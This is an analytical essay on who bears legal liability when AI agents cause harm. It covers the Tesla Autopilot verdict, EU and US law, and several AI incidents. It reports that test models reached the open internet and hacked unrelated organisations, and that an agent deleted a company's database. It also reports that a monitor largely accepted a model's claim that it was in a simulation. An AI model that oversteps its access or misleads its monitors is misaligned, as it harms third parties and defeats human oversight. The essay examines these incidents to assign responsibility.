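Irregular bears most of the fault for the open network. It built the environments, and keeping them closed was a basic part of its service. Its best excuse is that the incidents were rare and hard to spot in logs full of simulated attacks. That explains why it missed them once the tests were running, but not why nobody tried beforehand to reach the internet from inside the environment. That check would have revealed the problem without anyone reading a log.

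The cause was probably at Irregular, although Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests that the fault might be more evenly shared. Some tests need internet access to be realistic, so one company may have thought that the other wanted it, and Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up. But the same thing happened to other clients. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google as one issue. Four laboratories are unlikely to have misunderstood the same vendor separately.

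Commercial pressure may have contributed. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Jens Rasmussen would have expected checks to slip under such deadlines. The laboratories, as Irregular's customers, help set these deadlines.

Anthropic had duties of its own. It chose to run powerful models without their usual filters, and it admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It could have tested the connection as easily as Irregular. It also told the models something false about their situation, though it believed the statement was true. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, which helps explain why the January incident went unnoticed.

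Anthropic's new rules for outside testers, published on 31 August, divide the work more clearly. Testers must verify before every evaluation that the network is closed, confirm that the task can be solved, state which systems are in scope, and monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone leaves a connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

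In July, Anthropic suggested that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The reruns cast some doubt on this, because a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. A limit set at the beginning might work better than one inserted halfway through an attack. But monitoring would have to catch the cases where it didn't, and a monitor can fail for the same reason as the model. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. It flagged about 1% of the actions, compared with about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning.

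It is reasonable to expect a model to stop or ask when its target seems to belong to someone else. If it doesn't, its developer is responsible, because the developer decides how the model is trained and the model can't compensate a victim. Here Anthropic both developed the model and ordered the tests. It wrote in July that, in keeping with a blameless review, it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That commits Anthropic to making the fixes, but it doesn't establish who was at fault or who should pay the affected organisations. In August, The Record reported that it was unclear whether the police or any regulator had opened an investigation.

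Anthropic has also traced part of Mythos 5's behaviour to a decision it made before any of that model's tests went wrong. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without those exercises but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour. In a later experiment, a version trained on more exercises of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model.

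This choice looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The measured difference was small, and Anthropic had some weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. Even so, the company knew it was giving up a possible gain in caution for a product people preferred to use, and knew it would be testing the result with its safeguards off, so it had good reason to check the network itself.

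## Tesla in Florida: a jury divides fault for a design choice

No court appears to have divided the fault between Anthropic and Irregular, but a federal jury in Miami decided a similar question in August 2025, after a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, who had looked away from the road, and 33% to Tesla. One of the complaints against Tesla was about the roads on which it let Autopilot run, a choice much like deciding what an AI agent can access.

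### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S he had owned for about three months. Both sides largely accepted the facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom sent the main claims to trial. McGee had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. The software limited the car to 45 mph away from highways, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo survived with severe injuries.

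The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up.

Tesla wrote in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". The software still ran on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road. Nothing enforced the manual's restriction, just as nothing enforced the written rules that PocketOS gave its agent. Yet the car evidently had some way to distinguish highways from other roads, because it applied the 45 mph limit only away from highways.

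In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. It argues that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, rejected the idea, but the letter Tesla cites dates from June 2020, so it can't have influenced how the car worked in 2019.

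Autopilot had a lock-out for inattentive drivers, which McGee had triggered 23 times in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded the lock-outs but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning chime away from another lock-out.

### What Tesla owes

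The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) breaks this down into $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| All compensatory damages | $129,000,000 |
| McGee's 67% | $86,430,000 |
| Tesla's 33% | $42,570,000 |
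| Punitive damages | $200,000,000 |
| Tesla's total ($42,570,000 + $200,000,000) | $242,570,000 |

*Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the website CarComplaints, gives the same total. Tesla doesn't have to cover McGee's $86.43 million. He was not a defendant at trial because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, Fortune (2025) reports.

About 82% of the damages against Tesla are punitive, and the jury did not divide those. Tesla's 33% share of the fault is therefore a poor guide to how much the verdict would cost the company. Tesla could have paid far less by accepting an offer to settle for $60 million, which it refused, according to Fortune (2025).

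In February 2026 Bloom declined to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she found no new arguments in Tesla's request. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

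Part of the appeal depends on the jury's finding that Tesla was 33% at fault. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The punitive award is well below the cap if the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would make it $387 million, but above it if the cap is based only on Tesla's share, which would make it $127.71 million. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that only its share should count, which would reduce the total it owes to $170.28 million. It also argued that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share, which would reduce the total to $85.14 million. Under either argument, a smaller share of the fault would also lower the limit on punitive damages.

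Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, objects to any punitive damages. The plaintiffs tried the case only under strict liability, a rule that makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. The jury could therefore hold Tesla liable without finding it careless, but punitive damages require grave misconduct. This is a serious objection to the $200 million, though it doesn't apply to the $42.57 million. The foundation also accepts that Florida courts have sometimes allowed punitive damages in strict liability cases when the misconduct was separately and clearly proven.

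The plaintiffs also struggled to get the crash data. Electrek reports that Tesla told them certain data did not exist, that an independent researcher recovered it, and that the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. A customer harmed by an agent may have the same difficulty, since the vendor often holds the most complete log.

### Three kinds of defect

US product liability is mostly state law, and it recognises three kinds of defect. Each treats the passage of time a little differently.

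A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. The plaintiff must show that the defect existed when the product left the maker, which gets harder as time passes. If someone altered the product in the meantime, the maker will blame the alteration. Bloom dismissed this claim against Tesla (Stempel, 2025). Software rarely has defects of this kind because every copy is the same, though Google's blank setting comes close because it gave UniSuper's private cloud an end date that nobody intended.

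A product has a design defect when every copy works as the maker intended but the design itself is unsafe. A Florida plaintiff can prove a design defect under either of two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in another foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This second test weighs risks against costs, much like the usual formula for negligence. Many other states require proof of an alternative design.

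The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car lacked: a geofence that would have kept Autopilot off roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors already used a geofence to stop drivers from turning on its own system, Super Cruise, outside the roads it was designed for.

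The Chamber replies that such features were not customary in the industry in 2019, that ordinary buyers didn't expect them, and that they have drawbacks, such as a car braking for a hazard that isn't there and getting hit from behind. That risk is a reason to be careful with automatic braking, but it doesn't justify rejecting a geofence. The main drawback of a geofence is that attentive drivers lose a useful feature on rural roads.

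Tesla's better argument is on causation, because a geofence would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for the phone anyway, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Bloom let the jury decide because the plaintiffs needed to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash. They had evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent, and McGee testified that he expected it to avoid a collision.

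Florida law requires juries to judge a design by what was known and feasible when the product was made, so a safer system invented in 2022 would not count against a 2019 car. The rule helped Tesla less than it might have, because the NTSB's recommendation and General Motors' geofence both came before McGee bought his car.

It is harder to apply to a cloud service, which never leaves its maker's control. Railway's deletion command was years old in April 2026, but Railway was still running it and could have changed it at any time before the PocketOS agent used it. A court could reasonably judge such a design by the standards at the time of the damage, which would leave a vendor little protection for old decisions.

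The third kind is a warning defect, where the maker fails to tell users about a risk they wouldn't otherwise recognise. Tesla said that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road, and that it warned drivers anyway. Stempel reports that the claim went to trial partly because drivers might find it hard to learn Autopilot's risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen. A warning can also lose its effect when a product passes to people who never saw it.

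Even a clear warning may not be enough. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, holds that a warning doesn't replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. Railway's sentence about wiped backups was clear, but a 48-hour delay would have protected customers who never read it.

### When a later act lets the designer off

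McGee's inattention came last and accounted for the larger share of the fault, so Tesla argued that he was the sole cause. Courts assess this argument by asking whether there was a superseding cause, a later event that ends an earlier party's legal responsibility.

A later act doesn't end that responsibility merely because it was careless or because the harm would not have happened without it. The main question is whether the earlier party could reasonably have foreseen the later act. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could avoid liability only if McGee's behaviour was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". Bloom ruled that an injury can have several legal causes and that Tesla's design did not have to be the main one.

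Foreseeable misuse is the same idea applied to the product's design. A maker must consider the mistakes users are likely to make, but it doesn't have to build a product that nobody can misuse. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls the extent of that duty an old question in product liability. Tesla knew more than most makers about likely mistakes. It had recorded McGee's lock-outs, and in a survey it commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That is about 7%, which suggests that the ordinary consumer was not confused, but 7% of a large number of customers is still a lot of drivers to leave out of a safety plan.

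This doctrine sets no time limit. If the October deletion at the retailer had harmed someone outside the company, the eight months since February would matter only as far as they made the later events harder to foresee. It is entirely foreseeable that other people will put new files in shared storage. In 2016 it would have been hard to predict that someone would connect an AI agent through an old account, but it is easy to predict now. A separate kind of law, the statute of repose, does end claims because of age alone. In Florida the limit for most products is twelve years after delivery to the first buyer.

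A deliberate crime is more likely than carelessness to count as a superseding cause. If a thief had found the token at PocketOS, Railway would have had a stronger argument that the theft ended its responsibility. That argument could still fail, because courts make an exception when the missing precaution was meant to prevent that crime, and limits on a token exist in large part to keep thieves out.

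The agent's own decision fits the doctrine badly, because superseding causes are usually human acts or natural events, and an agent's action is partly the output of a product that one of the defendants sells. A developer that called its agent's action unforeseeable would be using its own product's behaviour as an excuse. Zhang and colleagues' tests would also make it hard to argue that overstepping is unforeseeable. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that a company's safeguards were inadequate.

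### Makers of parts, and warnings after the sale

Several companies often contribute to one agent, so the rules for parts makers matter too. Under the Restatement, a company that sells a part is liable if the part is defective, or if the company took a substantial role in fitting it into the finished product and the combination was defective. Otherwise it isn't liable for what another company builds with the part. A lawsuit against Volvo over the Tempe crash would therefore have been weak, because Volvo supplied working emergency brakes and Uber arranged for them to switch off.

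Anthropic could make a similar argument about the general model behind PocketOS's agent, but it works only if the model itself was not defective. If a model tends to take credentials from unrelated files regardless of the tool it runs in, a plaintiff can argue that the part was defective before Cursor integrated it. A developer also loses some of this protection if it helps a customer tune an agent for a particular job.

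The duty to warn after a sale is unusual because it grows with time. Not every state recognises it. Under the Restatement, a seller must warn later if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, who probably don't know about the risk.
- It can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
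- The risk is serious enough to justify the cost.

A company that sold ladders through hardware shops would struggle to meet the second and third conditions. A cloud vendor usually has an email address for every customer, and it can see which tokens exist and when customers last used them. Later human acts count against the designer here, because the vendor can learn from one customer's mistake what to warn the others about. It can also learn this from complaints like the one on Railway's forum about destructive tokens.

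### One $100,000 loss

In a hypothetical case, an agent manages the cooling in a warehouse. An engineer gave it that access months earlier for a test, and nobody revoked it. The agent turns the cooling off to save power and spoils $100,000 worth of another company's medicines. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to the deployer that runs the warehouse, 30% to the vendor of the control software, and 10% to the owner of the medicines, who ignored a temperature alarm.

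Under comparative fault, a victim's own share of the fault reduces what the victim can recover, so the owner can claim at most $90,000. How much the owner can collect from each party depends on whether the state uses several liability, where each party owes only its own share, or joint and several liability, where the victim can collect the whole sum from any one responsible party.

| Rule | If the deployer can pay | If the deployer is bankrupt |
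|---|---|---|
| Several liability | The owner collects $60,000 from the deployer and $30,000 from the vendor | The owner collects $30,000 and loses $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | The owner can collect $90,000 from either; a party that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other | The owner collects $90,000 from the vendor, which can't get its extra $60,000 back |

The jury's percentages are the same in every cell. The rules differ only in who bears the risk that one party can't pay. Many states mix the two, for example by applying joint and several liability only to a party whose share of fault is above a certain level.

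Florida largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006, so Tesla owes only 33% of the compensatory damages. Under the older rule, the plaintiffs could have collected all $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's settlement, and Tesla would have had to seek McGee's share from him.

Florida juries can also assign a share of fault to someone who isn't a defendant, as this one did with McGee. This gives each defendant a reason to blame someone absent from the case, because the victim can't collect that person's share from the defendants. In an access case, the obvious person to blame is the engineer who left. Blaming her would not help her old employer much, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' careless work on the job and remains liable after they leave. An outside contractor who set up the account and then went out of business would be a better target.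 The agent itself can't have a share, since it isn't a legal person and has no money, so the jury has to assign any share it would have given the agent to the company that trained, supplied or used it.

Since 2023, Florida has barred plaintiffs from recovering anything in most such suits if they bear more than half the fault. Neither plaintiff in the Tesla case bore any, but companies that lose data through their own agents often chose the agent, stored the token and skipped the backup. If a Florida jury put 49% of the fault on such a company, it could recover 51% of its damages, but if the jury put 51% on it, it would recover nothing.

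### Whether an agent is a product

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have disagreed about whether software on its own counts as a product. That question hardly mattered in Miami because Tesla sold its software inside a car.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that a formula for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law because it was neither a physical object nor distributed commercially. The court compared it to information and guidance. In 2023, in the federal litigation over social media and teenagers, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers examined each platform feature separately rather than treating a platform as a whole, and asked how closely each feature resembled something in a physical product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Orlando allowed product claims over a chatbot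 app to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

Both later rulings came early in their cases, and neither binds other courts. Still, they suggest a workable distinction for agents. Product law would often not cover a complaint about what an agent wrote, but it could cover a complaint that the agent was able to delete a volume without confirmation. That complaint is about how the product works, like one about a saw with no guard. So are complaints about a geofence, or about a token that can't be limited to one job. European legislators have settled the point by statute.

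If a court decides that an agent is a service, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. If every company involved had been careful, a victim with only a negligence claim would recover nothing. Strict liability could still help, but only if the victim can show a defect, which in a design case usually requires some evidence that a safer version was possible.

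### Settings that the customer chose

In product law, a design is a decision by the maker. The retailer's February role was not a design, because the retailer did not sell it as a product. Anyone the role harmed would have to sue the retailer for negligence. But the options a vendor offers, and the one it sets as the default, are part of the vendor's design.

McGee chose to turn on Autopilot on Card Sound Road, which Tesla had chosen to allow. Tesla cited industry guidance under which the driver decides when and where to use such a system. Amazon similarly argued that users configure what Kiro may do. The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee and a third to Tesla. Tesla's share covers all the plaintiffs' complaints, so we can't tell how much of it was for the missing geofence.

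Some courts give a seller a defence when the customer knowingly turns down a safety feature. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm, and one of its buses later backed into an employee. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. It said a product without an optional safety device is not defective if three things are true: the buyer knows the product well and knows the device is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks of going without it.

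A vendor would have a good argument of this kind if a customer read a clear warning and then switched off an agent's requests for approval. Railway would have a poor one, because it never offered Crane a domains-only token to turn down. The defence also weakens as staff change, because the operator who inherits a setting may not know that anyone chose it, even if the person who declined the feature understood the risk.

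### Lost data and the economic loss rule

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo had suffered physical harm, so they could sue Tesla even though they had bought nothing from it. Most agent failures so far have caused businesses to lose time, sales and data. Product liability often doesn't cover such losses.

Under the economic loss rule, a business generally can't use product liability to recover purely financial losses from a product that fails or damages only itself. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines on four ships had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships had no product-liability claim, because commercial parties can negotiate in advance who bears such a risk and set the price accordingly. The case was decided under maritime law, but most states have a similar rule.

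The rule has an exception for damage to other property. The medicines in the warehouse qualify, because they were physical goods separate from the cooling software. Courts have not settled whether a customer's data on a vendor's servers also counts as other property. PocketOS got its data back, so its remaining loss looks purely financial.

In 2013 Florida's supreme court limited the economic loss rule, which bars tort claims for purely financial losses, to product liability cases. A company that persuaded a Florida court to treat an agent as a product could rely on strict liability, but the rule could then defeat its claim if its losses were only financial. If it sued for negligence over a service instead, it would avoid the rule but have to prove carelessness, and a court might still limit it to a contract claim.

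The contract usually favours whoever wrote it. Cloud vendors' standard terms commonly exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's liability at roughly the last few months' fees. A large deployer can negotiate a higher cap, or a promise that the vendor will delay deletions, but a company the size of PocketOS normally accepts the standard terms. The car rental firms that lost their bookings probably had no contract with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, and their losses were financial. Their most realistic claim was therefore against PocketOS, under whatever terms it had given them.

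## New liability laws in the EU and the United States

American courts still disagree about whether software on its own is a product. The European Union has legislated that its product liability rules will cover software, including AI systems, from December 2026. The rules also hold a maker responsible for defects that arise while it can still update the product, so a vendor can't easily escape liability for an old design decision. The United States has no comparable federal law. Colorado has passed a rule for dividing fault between AI companies, but only in discrimination cases, and members of Congress have proposed several broader laws.

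### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets out the new rules, which each member state has to write into its own law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, they cover only products that companies first place on the market or bring into use after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

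Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. The date is clear for a toaster, but not for a cloud service that opened in 2020 and has changed every week since. Under the directive, a software update that changes a product enough creates a new product on the day of the update. A vendor that has made only small changes to an old service could argue that the 1985 rules still apply.

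Liability under the directive is strict. Software is a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Information, such as e-books and bare source code, is not a product. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If a company builds such software into a paid agent, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteer who wrote it.

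A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how people can be expected to use the product, including when they lose concentration, as George McGee did in Florida. They also have to consider how the product could be affected by other products that people are likely to connect to it. A company that sells cloud storage in 2027 should therefore expect customers to connect agents to it. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a developer would gain little by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent did.

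### Defects that arise after the sale

A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected digital service or a substantial modification within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A maker has control for as long as it can supply updates itself or through another company.

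The directive's rule suits latent conditions well because cloud vendors can nearly always change a product after release. Suppose a vendor releases a broad type of token in 2027, when most customers use it for simple scripts, and the token becomes dangerous by 2029 because most customers now run agents. If liability depended only on the token's condition at release, the parties would have to argue about whether it was already defective in 2027. Under the directive, that date matters much less because the vendor could have narrowed the token's access at any time.

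The directive can make a maker liable if a missing update leaves a product unsafe and someone suffers damage, although it doesn't oblige makers to issue updates. Its preamble discusses security vulnerabilities, so courts would have to decide whether this rule also covers a missing safeguard such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. A maker isn't liable if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

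Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the maker still controls the product after launch, knowledge that becomes available during that period counts too. Member states may abolish this defence. A later improvement does not by itself prove that the older version was defective, so a vendor can fix a dangerous default setting without conceding liability for it.

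Another company becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where no other safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
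- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Rebuilding a read-only research agent so that it can pay invoices, and then selling it, would probably qualify, but choosing a broad role from a vendor's menu probably would not, because the vendor had foreseen that choice. The company that rebuilt the agent could still avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part its changes had not affected.

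Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but ordinary updates do not. A vendor that launched a product in 2027 and broke it with a small update in 2036 would therefore face new claims for only about a year. Ten years is still long enough to cover most old access decisions, such as Google's blank setting, which took about a year to cause harm.

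### Proof and payment

A victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Such rules include any legal requirement for the product to keep logs.

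Courts must also presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect. In very technical cases, where proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. One example in the preamble is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, but they still give it a strong reason to keep good records and hand them over.

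Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce what they owe, although the victim's own fault can. Suppose a family hires a technician to connect an agent to its photo archive. The technician grants the agent full access and later goes out of business. A year after the set-up, the agent deletes the archive, and recovering it costs €6,000. Both the agent and the storage product were defective, and a court would put 50% of the fault on the technician, 30% on the storage vendor and 20% on the agent's maker.

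Under several liability, the vendor would owe €1,800 and the maker €1,200, and the family would probably never recover the other €3,000. Under the directive, the family can collect all €6,000 from either company. The company that pays can seek a contribution from the other, and from the technician if national law allows it, but it can't require the family to pursue the technician instead. It can't rely on a liability cap in its terms of service either, because the directive forbids contracts that limit a victim's claim.

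### Why PocketOS would fall outside

These protections apply only to people, not companies. The directive covers death and injury, damage to property that the victim doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work at all. If a defective product ruined a laptop and erased a calendar that a self-employed designer used for both work and family, she could claim for the laptop but not the calendar.

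A European company in PocketOS's position would have no claim under the directive, because it is a company and used the lost data for business. Railway also restored the data, and the directive doesn't count data that a victim can recover at no cost as a material loss. The remaining harm, two days of disruption, was purely financial and can't support a claim on its own. The same exclusion would bar claims by the car rental firms, and even by a holidaymaker who arrived to find no booking. All of them could still sue under national contract or negligence law.

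In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people and businesses prove claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI systems. For example, courts could have presumed a link between a defendant's carelessness and what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and later withdrew the proposal. As a result, the EU has detailed common rules for makers, but national law still largely determines the liability of a deployer that grants an agent too much access.

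### Colorado's division of fault

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that the law replaces a stricter 2024 act and drops that act's duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers by relative fault. It creates no new joint and several liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

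An employer might connect a recruiting agent to its personnel archive, which includes records of medical leave. The engineer who grants the access then leaves the company. A year later the agent ranks employees for promotion and puts those with long absences last, and a court finds disability discrimination. If the court assigns 80% of the fault to the employer and 20% to the developer, the developer's liability will depend on what it had told customers to do. The developer could escape liability if it had documented the agent for use with CVs only. It would have a weaker defence if its own default setting had given the agent access to the whole archive, because the law covers uses that a developer configured.

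The law generally voids contract terms that would make the developer cover the employer's 80%, or make the employer cover the developer's share. This prevents the larger company from using its standard terms to undo the court's division of fault.

Developers must also tell deployers about important updates, including relevant changes to default settings, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years. The records may include version numbers and change logs. They would help show which version of a system made a decision, but the law doesn't specifically require a record of who gave the system access to what.

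Colorado's fault rule applies only to discrimination claims over important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The law creates no new right to sue, and its definition of automated decision-making excludes databases, data storage and web hosting. The rule does not cover an agent that deletes a company's files. It is useful mainly as a model of how a legislature could divide fault between two kinds of AI company.

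### Proposals in Congress

None of the main federal proposals on AI liability had become law by early December 2026. The most ambitious, the SAFE AI Act, is now a discussion draft. Three members of the House outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

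*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two narrower proposals, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and one from Representative Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft in September.

| Proposal | What it would do about liability | Form |
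|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
| Trahan's draft | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft released in October |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Make developers liable for not reasonably limiting how well their models can hack | Announced by October |
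| Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws | Reported in September |

Two older bills take opposite approaches to AI liability. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability regime for AI, but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* found it unclear whether the administration would support it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have protected developers from some lawsuits in exchange for transparency. VentureBeat reported that it would take effect on 1 December 2025 if enacted as written, but Congress had not enacted it by then.

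The SAFE AI Act's focus on third parties would help the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during tests, since they had no dealings with Anthropic. It might not help PocketOS, which had chosen to use the agent. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long delay at the current pace of AI development.

All four proposals in the table focus on AI companies, mostly developers. That makes sense when a model attacks a stranger's system, because the developer trained the model and the victim couldn't have negotiated any protection, but it makes less sense when the main problem is a forgotten role or a token with hidden permissions. Railway didn't develop the model that deleted PocketOS's database, so a law aimed only at model developers would leave Railway's part in the failure to ordinary state law.

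### The White House and the FTC

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

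Weil's point is strongest for hacking. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove if nobody told the agent to break in. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Paul Ohm of Georgetown University made the same point to a Senate subcommittee. A victim can still sue a careless company for negligence.

Besides relying on lawsuits, the administration has told AI companies, through a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, to report incidents and repair any harm. Hashim and colleagues report that the group has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These demands look much like new rules, though Congress didn't pass them.

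The administration's clearest statement about agents came from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he objected to language that makes agents sound human, because he thinks companies use it to avoid liability. He said nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

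Ferguson is right that an agent can't pay damages or answer to a regulator, but his example covers only an agent that follows instructions. Nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a volume, and identifying the person who gave it a routine task doesn't show whether Crane, Railway, Cursor or Anthropic was most at fault. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, takes Ferguson's position to mean that responsibility will also follow whoever granted the agent its authority. That extension is sensible but goes further than Ferguson's remark about tools.

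Ferguson's earlier record suggests that he would consider the user's responsibility first. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because other people would be misusing it. The FTC later cancelled the order. The two positions are consistent if the responsible party is whoever directs the tool, which in the cyber tests was the laboratories. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that includes agents operating outside their test environments.

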